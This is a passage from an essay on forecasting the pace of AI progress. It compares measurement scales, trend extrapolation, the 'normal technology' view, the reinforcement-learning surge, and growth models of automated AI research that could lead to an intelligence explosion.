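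*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the general rule, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so any rescaling that preserves the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, equal distances mean equal differences, so the only changes allowed are moving the zero and stretching the scale evenly, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Neither change can turn acceleration into deceleration. A claim that AI is accelerating therefore needs at least an interval scale, while a claim that one model is better than another needs only an ordinal one.

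Scores with a ceiling are especially misleading. Suppose a model's success rate goes from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9. In percentage points, the second gain is a tenth of the first. But each step cuts failures by a factor of ten, so by that measure the two gains are equal. Engineers call each such step adding a "nine" of reliability. Fogelson and colleagues roughly estimate that halving the error rate takes about ninety times as much training compute.

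They use this to compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so after t years the first has effective compute bᵗC₀ and the second has aᵗC₀, where b > a. If the measure has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap between them closes. The number of nines has no limit and rises with the logarithm of compute, so the gap is proportional to t(log b − log a) and grows forever. For measures without a limit that grow in a well-behaved way, the gap closes only if the measure grows even more slowly than log log C, which itself grows very slowly.

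Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. The first checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Eventually both AI developers' models are nearly always right, and one developer's extra compute stops mattering to her. The second wants to hand over the longest task she can with a tolerable rate of error, and she keeps benefiting from the bigger model. The engineers want different things from the models, and neither is mistaken about them.

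Researchers have also read METR's data in different ways. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to time horizons in hours, so "acceleration" there means gaining more hours per year. It put the point of fastest growth at June 2025 but left open whether progress will plateau. The research group Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the logarithm of the horizon, so "acceleration" means doubling more often. On that scale, steady doubling is not acceleration, and an exponential curve would be a double exponential in hours.

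### The argument that capability has no natural scale

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of these scales is the right one. If one student gets six questions out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths but isn't 50 percent better. To know how much better, we would need to know how the score relates to whatever the test measures, and how that relates to what people care about. A loose connection is enough to rank the students, but not to tell how far apart they are.

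Lewis's best example is the time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve. If hours were units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of AI research to Opus 4.5. (The same figures are also hard to reconcile with an S-curve that was supposed to be flattening by then.) Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a doubling of the horizon might be an ordinary step in ability.

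The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to do better by merging many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability, except where the benchmark is far too easy or too hard. In practice it uses a smooth S-shaped curve,

score = σ(α(C − D))

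where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

Lewis objects that the measured distances between models depend on the curve σ. With the usual curve and α set to 1, a rise in score from 27 to 50 percent is one unit of capability, and a rise from 27 to 88 percent is three. A straight line with flat ends would give different distances, and it fits the benchmark data about equally well. He concedes that the choice of curve affects the fine detail more than the overall picture. He worries more that people keep designing new benchmarks to suit the latest models, so a change in the tests could be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

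Epoch AI is more confident, and says in its *FAQ* that the ECI scale is linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope means faster progress. It chose the numbers arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also accepts that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

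This is a good defence of using the ECI consistently, but "impressive" is too strong. The original paper estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be twice GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that this mismatch may come from sparse data on early models, or from so many models coming out in between that people hardly noticed the total change. Either explanation may be right, but people's impressions still wouldn't confirm the scale.

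A commenter on Lewis's essay replied that temperature isn't simple either. Thermometers that rely on different physical properties can agree at freezing and boiling but disagree in between, and scientists made temperature useful by testing what they could predict from it. Lewis also discusses thermometers and thinks AI measurement has much further to go, mainly because there are so few fixed points to calibrate against.

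The best reply is to measure something that already has units. METR (2026) describes a family of metrics based on what people and AI systems achieve for a given amount of time or money. One is the cost for a human to reach a fixed result, divided by the cost for an AI. If a person would charge $1,000 for a task and an AI does it equally well for $10, the ratio is 100, and understanding it requires no theory of intelligence. Similarly, many models of self-improvement track how efficiently AI uses compute, where "twice as efficient" has a plain meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that such a model describes only an efficiency explosion, not the growth of intelligence itself.

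METR warns that some measures based on people also become undefined or uninformative once an AI beats people at every level of spending. The cost ratio still works, but only for results that a human could reach at some price, and takeoff is by definition the period when AI goes far beyond such results.

Some claims about pace are still meaningful under Lewis's argument. He allows that people can roughly compare some differences without a scale. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, if AI made a century's worth of scientific discoveries in a year, the rate of discovery would not be constant on any sensible scale. The choice of scale matters most for smaller changes, such as a trend that becomes 50% steeper, and much of the current evidence concerns changes of that sort.

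### Eight positions on AI progress

The table below adapts Huggett's to AI. The adaptation is new, and the people who hold these views did not choose their own rows. A constant rate means that the time horizon, or a similar measure, keeps growing at about its past rate on a logarithmic scale until AI is well past human level.

| Kind of cause | State | Rate | What someone in this position expects | Status |
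|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | Steady | Constant | More compute and better methods continue the trend, and research still needs people | Occupied |
| Same as today | Steady | Changing | The trend speeds up or slows down along with inputs such as compute, and research still needs people | Occupied |
| Same as today | Directional | Constant | AI takes over research, but new ideas get harder to find and the pace holds | Occupied |
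| Same as today | Directional | Changing | AI takes over research, and familiar kinds of progress come much faster | Occupied |
| Different | Steady | Constant | People discover a new principle, and progress stays on trend | Nearly empty |
| Different | Steady | Changing | People discover a new principle that breaks the trend, and research still needs them | Disputed |
| Different | Directional | Constant | AI takes over research and finds new principles, and progress stays on trend | Nearly empty |
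| Different | Directional | Changing | A new principle lets AI take over research and breaks the trend | Occupied |

Two rows are nearly empty because people usually propose a new cause to explain a break in the trend. But new causes are also compatible with an unbroken trend. A long, smooth trend can come from a series of quite different technologies, each taking over as the last one runs out, and in geology Buffon and Carpenter both combined unfamiliar causes with constant rates.

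The sixth row is disputed because the situation it describes may not last. People who expect human researchers to stumble on a powerful new principle usually expect the resulting AI to take over the research soon afterwards, which belongs in the last row. Over a short enough period, their view could fit either row.

Good's two ideas also belong in different rows. Machines that design better machines, by methods like those people use, would go in the fourth row if the process sped up. If we add his suggestion that later machines would devise new principles, the forecast moves to the last row. The explosion could look identical in both cases, but in the last row we would have much less reason to expect today's trends in compute and algorithms to predict it.

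### Where the comparison with geology breaks down

Geologists can check their claims about the past against the rocks. During the argument over the Scablands, anybody could go and look at the gravel bars. AI forecasters have nothing comparable to examine because they are arguing about the future. The catastrophists among them therefore can't use Whewell's best argument, that the Alps themselves show what the Earth's forces can do. Their opponents are also worse off than Lyell, who could ask whether ordinary earthquakes were enough to raise a particular bed of shells, because nobody can yet check whether compute and ordinary research are enough to produce a system that doesn't exist.

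Catastrophism about AI also differs from geological catastrophism in when it places the most violent change. Romano describes a version of the geological view, supported by Sedgwick, in which the Earth's forces weakened as the planet cooled from a crude and perhaps molten beginning to its present calm. Catastrophists about AI expect the calm to come first. A geologist who underestimated past upheavals got the history wrong, but a forecaster who assumes a quiet decade is typical might be unprepared for the next one.

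Unlike the volcanoes Lyell studied, AI developers also react to what people write about their work. A forecast of rapid progress might attract the investment that makes it come true, or frighten governments into slowing it down. Epoch AI points out that companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and that the metrics on which it found acceleration are concentrated in those areas. A trend in AI can therefore be steady partly because companies are trying to meet it.

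The most serious difficulty is telling a difference in kind from a difference in state. Suppose AI systems did all of AI research by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and keeping what worked. Human researchers already do those things, so in one sense nothing would be new. But many copies would work at once, and each generation of systems would build the next without human involvement. Ord stresses the time each cycle takes, which could fall a long way if no step had to wait for a human. This arrangement looks a lot like a configurational cause, and geologists never agreed whether those belong under kind or state.

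The simplest rule is to record automated research under state and to keep "different kind" for a process that today's research doesn't contain. Otherwise a single event would fill two columns, and no one could be recorded as believing in directional change with familiar causes. Ord's inclusive definition of self-improvement supports this rule, since it offers no obvious place to draw a line between human and automated research. But the rule is a choice, and someone who thinks a closed loop would behave like nothing before it could fairly move the fourth row's forecast to the eighth.

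The table still helps separate claims that need different evidence. If time horizons start doubling every two months, that is evidence about the rate of progress, but not about who is doing the research. If a laboratory finds that its AI systems do most of the research while progress continues at the same pace, that is evidence for directional change and against the idea that automation must speed up progress.

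Some evidence suggests that this kind of sorting identifies real disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that opposing sides rarely differed over current facts. On existential risk, the sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Speakers also left about 40 percent of their definitions unstated, apparently because they thought them obvious. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the present state of the technology but differed over, among other things, how fast capability will arrive. They could be disagreeing about how long progress will take, whether it will come in jumps, or whether it will speed up, and whether it speeds up depends on the scale each has in mind.

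## Views that expect no lasting change of pace

The first three rows of the table cover people who expect AI progress to keep coming from today's causes and don't expect it to speed up permanently. In the near term, some expect present trends to continue unchanged, while others think the recent burst of progress will soon end. But they all have to explain why research wouldn't get faster, and stay faster, as AI does more of it.

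### Why faster research tasks might not mean much faster progress

The usual explanation is that some of the work won't speed up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can help with tasks that fill 50 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times faster, the project takes 55 days. If AI does them a hundred times faster, it takes 50.5. Even if those tasks took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so the project can go at most twice as fast.

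Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain in AI research, a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would only slightly raise the overall pace.

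The size of the speed-up depends almost entirely on p, the share of the work that AI can help with. AI can multiply the speed by at most 1/(1 − p), which is 2 if it can help with half the work, 10 if it can help with 90 percent and 100 if it can help with 99 percent. So the fact that there will always be bottlenecks isn't enough to show that the speed-up will be small. Even a doubling is not small, since it would match the speed-up in METR's time horizons in 2024 and 2025, but with a fixed bottleneck it could happen only once.

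Several things could be the slow part. One is work that AI does badly, perhaps including choosing which experiments to run. Another is anything that takes physical time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 projection commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that training a leading model takes about two months, and nobody learns the final result until it finishes. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that this limit may matter much more if automation rapidly increases the supply of researchers.

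These bottlenecks support different rows of the table. The state is steady if the slow part is work that only people can do. But if the slow part is waiting for training runs, AI could take over every research task and the pace might still stay the same.

### Trend extrapolation

The simplest forecast is that current trends will continue. Epoch AI thinks this should be the baseline unless there is an obvious reason for a trend to stop, and it checked whether any of the main inputs would run out before 2030.

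If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training run of 2030 will use roughly 10²⁹ calculations, about a thousand times as many as the largest runs of 2025. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete such a run. The hardware would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier projection, estimated that the supply of chips would allow a run between 5,000 and 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's, a range that shows how uncertain the limits on scaling are.

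Electricity is a harder problem. The largest training runs already used more than 100 megawatts in 2025, and if the trend continues they will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants can generate. In 2026 the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks companies could cope by spreading a run over several data centres and by quickly adding solar panels, batteries or gas generators.

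Developers could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027, but models can also learn from images, video and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. In mathematics and programming, computers can check many of the answers, so a small set of human-written problems can produce a lot of training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of tokens (fragments of words) from people led to trillions of tokens of generated training data.

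So far, spending on compute has kept growing at a similar rate. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Inputs that grow exponentially don't have to make progress accelerate, because each step forward may need more of them than the last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies the yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get about 11, which it rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, capability rises by one step a year for as long as the inputs keep growing. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year.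 The report considers both possibilities and doesn't choose between them.

Growth in research could still offset the rising difficulty of improvements after AI takes over the research. Suppose each improvement in algorithms takes twice as much research as the last, and the total amount of research doubles every year. There will be about one improvement a year, whether the extra research comes from new graduates or from AI systems. If AI made the amount of research quadruple every year, there would be about two. So anyone who expects the trend to continue after automation has to believe either that AI will only keep research growing at about its old rate, or that something else, such as compute for experiments, is the real limit.

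*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, takes roughly this position. It accepts that AI is abruptly transforming research jobs and that self-improvement is real, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff, so it is closest to the row where AI takes over research and the pace holds. Epoch AI's projection fits better in the row where research still needs people, but only loosely, because it uses trend lines as a starting point and doesn't predict that people will remain essential. Epoch AI describes rapid automation of AI research as hard to rule out, and as a key way that progress could outrun the projection.

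There is no obvious reason for research to get harder at just the rate needed to offset the growth in AI researchers. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as it has computers to run it. Epoch AI answers a related worry about breakthroughs with the historical record. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an enormous improvement and didn't disrupt the trend in training compute, so a disruption in the next five years seems unlikely. This is decent evidence about new methods but weaker evidence about automation, because the Transformer didn't do any research. The better reply is that new algorithms seem to depend on compute for their development, so a million AI researchers would still have to share the same machines to test their ideas.

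The inputs also can't keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total only triples, they will have about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

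This makes it hard to extend the trend lines far past 2030. Either growth in compute slows and progress probably slows with it, or the economy changes so much that "the trend continued" would be an odd description. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, though. Even with flat spending, companies would add chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep training new models on the compute they had.

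Extrapolation also works badly for tasks on which AI still scores zero. In 2025 Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help, which it thought could plausibly happen before 2030, though it had no trend to extend. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 list of AI achievements includes a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a problem mathematicians had worked on for decades. Epoch AI offered its projection as a minimum, so the proof doesn't refute it, but for the same reason the projection doesn't rule out progress speeding up.

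### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. The title is a bit unfortunate, because people take it to mean that AI won't matter much, though Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. They think AI's effects will arrive over decades, as those of earlier technologies did, and that people can and should stay in control.

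Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and early users work out what the products are good for. Finally, organisations restructure around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

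His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried swapping the steam engine for an electric one, which didn't work well. The big gains came when they realised they could send power anywhere in the building, and so lay out the whole factory around the assembly line. This also required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws, and the whole change took 40 years.

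Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and being accountable for it. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the whole job at most one and a half times as fast. He compares the programmer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the heavy lifting.

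Narayanan also thinks people who are slow to adopt AI may know something that AI companies don't. An AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, which would make it of little use for automation. His team measured this sort of reliability in models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

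People sometimes don't use a capability even when it is a click away. Around the release of GPT-5, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly.

These claims are about AI's effects and imply very little about how capable AI will become. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that readers who accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Narayanan says that today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved again, because the remaining barriers are outside the laboratory. Someone could consistently believe this and also expect a superintelligent system in 2028 that hospitals wouldn't use properly until 2050. So the claim about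 effects doesn't belong in any one row of the table.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about capability. Narayanan thinks AI does much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on tasks where it can't, and he considers creativity the clearest example of a task that a computer can't check. He suspects that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they think about it, or sleep on it, in a way that current models cannot. He also doubts that superintelligence would help with everything. Nobody, however intelligent, will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too quickly, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this.

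Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues tested part of this directly. They took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave AI agents six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original researchers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of one of their main budgets unspent. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. The team also disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had got stuck on an early idea.

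These claims about capability fit the top row of the table, where familiar methods keep improving AI, people supply the judgment, and there is no explosion. Kapoor and Narayanan do expect quick progress on things that are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, so they aren't claiming that every measure will keep its old pace.

They also hedge more than they used to. In the O'Reilly article, Narayanan said recursive self-improvement would follow the usual patterns. In the 2026 keynote, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thinks nothing that happens in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. So he has kept his claim about effects but made his claim about capability conditional, which seems right given how different the support for the two claims is.

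The biggest problem with using this view to forecast takeoff is that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy. They build the models and tools and use them in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff going from writing code by hand, to copying short snippets out of chatbots, to using agents that could write and edit entire files, all within about five years, compared with 40 years for factory redesign. Criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change either. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and based their argument about misuse on building up society's defences instead of on slow adoption.

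Narayanan replies that "AI that builds its successor" could mean very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes, tests them automatically and keeps what works, which he calls glorified hyperparameter search (trying out different settings for a training run). At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI systems. A laboratory might reach the first without coming close to the second.

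This reply is reasonable, but it now depends on AI staying bad at open-ended research rather than on diffusion. The evidence that AI will stay bad at it is two rejected papers and some ideas about creativity that Narayanan himself says need testing. The recent results in mathematics don't settle the matter, because computers can check proofs. But finding a proof that had eluded people for decades seems to take at least some of what we normally call creativity.

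The claim that people will stay in charge is partly a recommendation. Narayanan says that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, the result would already be dystopian, however well-behaved the systems were. That is a reason to prevent such a future, not evidence that it won't happen. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a 2025 debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, shows that they disagreed about whether people would stay in charge. Kapoor expected many jobs to shift towards monitoring and checking AI. Lifland expected that stage to be brief because AI would soon do the monitoring better. In the scenario he co-wrote, the United States and China remove obstacles to adoption because they are racing each other.

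### The temporary surge

Other forecasters accept that AI progress sped up in 2024 but expect the old pace to return. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress on Epoch's capabilities index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Around the same time, companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also began to let models think for much longer before answering. These forecasters think both methods gave quick gains because companies had barely used them before.

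A made-up example shows why this would have to end. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to teach a model to predict text and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises total compute by only 9 percent. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third makes it five and a half times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's total compute.

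The timing of the acceleration fits this view. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that it began at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, so AI speeding up its own development is unlikely to have caused it. He bases the date on anecdotes, but the tools of early 2024 were weak enough that he is probably right. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of problem.

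In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord adds that reinforcement learning makes surprisingly poor use of extra compute. He finds that most of its benefit comes from letting models think productively for longer, with less improvement in answers of a fixed length. Companies must pay for this longer thinking every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training only once. Ord concludes that increases in compute will bring less progress than people had thought, which would lengthen timelines.

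*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the slowdown will come in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. A commenter on the post thought the slowdown might already have begun. On METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time, progress seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The ordinary 50 percent measure didn't clearly show this, and no general slowdown was obvious by late 2026.

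In the table, this view falls under familiar causes, a steady state and a changing rate. Over a long enough period, however, the rate would look constant, which was Whewell's complaint about uniformity in geology.

AI has had bumps before. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading researchers predicted machines with the general intelligence of an average person within a decade or two. When these didn't appear, funding and interest collapsed in the first AI winter. A second winter followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs built on hand-written rules. These worked well in narrow areas but became harder to extend and maintain as they grew. The expert systems boom is the closest parallel to the surge view, since in both cases a method's early gains come easily and later ones take more work.

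The comparison is limited because the surge view doesn't predict a winter. If time horizons returned to doubling every seven months, they would still grow more than threefold a year. AI companies also have paying customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors could still lose confidence, but that would be a separate reason for a slowdown.

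One objection is that companies may find another cheap method when the gains from reinforcement learning run out. Reinforcement learning took off when training bigger models had become harder, and if a new method turns up every couple of years, the temporary surges would add up to a faster trend. A defender can answer that many new methods already contributed to the old seven-month doubling, so the next one may only sustain that pace.

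It is harder to answer the worry that even a temporary surge might last long enough for AI to start speeding up its own development. *METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown but also works out what would happen without one. If the recent pace continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would be able to do tasks that take a person about six months. According to the paper, that would probably be enough to roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies, and the faster research would then begin to accelerate progress.

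## Views that expect AI research to speed itself up

The fourth row of the table covers people who expect AI to take over AI research and speed it up, without any new kind of cause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this view for policymakers. It describes a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better AI systems. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

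Researchers already carry out every step the loop needs. Other technologies have similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips, but engineers still do most of the design work. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing share of research tasks, so that each improvement speeds up more of the process than the last one did. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less, and they think the evidence shows that one is possible.

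In Huggett's terms this is actualistic directional catastrophism, the same system as Werner's.

### Why "slow takeoff" is not gradualism

Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" also belongs in this row, despite its name. He defines it as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now. The growth rate therefore rises about sixfold, and then about fivefold again to reach a one-year doubling.

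Christiano argued in 2018 that somebody will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might raise growth to 50 percent a year, and he expected years to pass between those systems and the ones that raise it to 100 percent. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as calling AI "another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so Christiano's view rejects jumps but accepts acceleration, and is not gradualism in Lyell's sense.

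History gives his prediction some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was not an exception. But there have been few big accelerations to test the prediction on, and output around 4000 BC has to be estimated without economic statistics from the time.

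A smooth process could also fail Christiano's test. A reply to the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do anything humans do, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a year when AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the four years before that, AI rose from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent, which nearly doubled the economy. Ordinary human growth completes the doubling, so takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would come when AI went from 12.5 to 125 percent of human output. In the preceding four years, AI would have added only about an eighth to the economy. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though AI output grew exponentially at a constant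 rate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, has the same ingredients on a much shorter schedule. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise it as a scenario in which recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence by 2027. If the economy responds quickly, world output has no time to double over four years before it doubles in one, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. If the new systems needed ten years to build factories and power stations, the four-year doubling might well come first, and the same events inside the laboratory would count as a slow takeoff.

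The scenario and Christiano therefore disagree about duration, and perhaps about how much change weaker AI will bring to the world first. They agree about the kind of cause and the direction of the state, and that the rate will change.

### The growth law and its threshold

Most of the mathematics starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

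dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is the quality of the software, such as how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but economists usually assume λ is lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

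Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes about twice as long. Adding researchers can offset this slowdown. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A requires about 41 percent more labour to keep the pace constant, so doubling the labour keeps it constant through two doublings of A. In general, doubling the labour offsets λ/β doublings of A. This ratio, which Chan and colleagues call r, is the returns to research effort.

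Now let AI do the research. If C is the compute that runs the AI researchers, the amount of labour is L = C · A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same machines. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

and the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β). With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. Each doubling of A now doubles the workforce. If that larger workforce pays for more than one further doubling, the next doubling comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still.

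Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. This differs from λ/β, the returns to research effort, although both equal 1 when λ equals β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. Either number shows whether progress accelerates, but the exponent shows how sharply. With an exponent of 1.3, each doubling takes about 19 percent less time than the one before. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns are still 2, but the exponent is 1.5 and each doubling takes 29 percent less time.

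If the returns (r) are below 1, the loop fades out unless growing compute sustains it. With that growth, software settles into steady exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. If r is 0.5, for example, software and compute grow equally fast. This steady growth corresponds to the table's third row, in which AI takes over research and the pace holds. Two people could therefore agree on everything about automation and still end up in different rows because they disagree about the returns.

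### Estimates of the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this number from the history of three subfields of AI, measuring research labour by how many people published in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90 percent intervals for two of the subfields include values well below 1.

To estimate how quickly progress might speed up, Chan and colleagues average the three sets of estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace of software progress in training. The next doubling takes 76 percent as long, or about three and a half months, and the one after that a little over two and a half. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that the returns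 stay at this level and that nothing else slows progress.

The λ value of 1.40 looks suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would much more than double the pace, as if they never got in each other's way. If λ were 1 and the returns were the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds, but it depends on λ as well as the estimate of r.

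The calculation also leaves out the initial jump in labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day, so expert-level AI with similar computing needs would amount to about 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between two million and 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands. If λ is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour immediately makes progress a thousand times faster. Leaving out this jump is sensible because economists have tested such equations mainly against growth of a few percent a year, but that also means there is no obvious reason to trust the equations once AI progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

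Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true returns lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and counting them would make the returns higher. A brilliant AI researcher might also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

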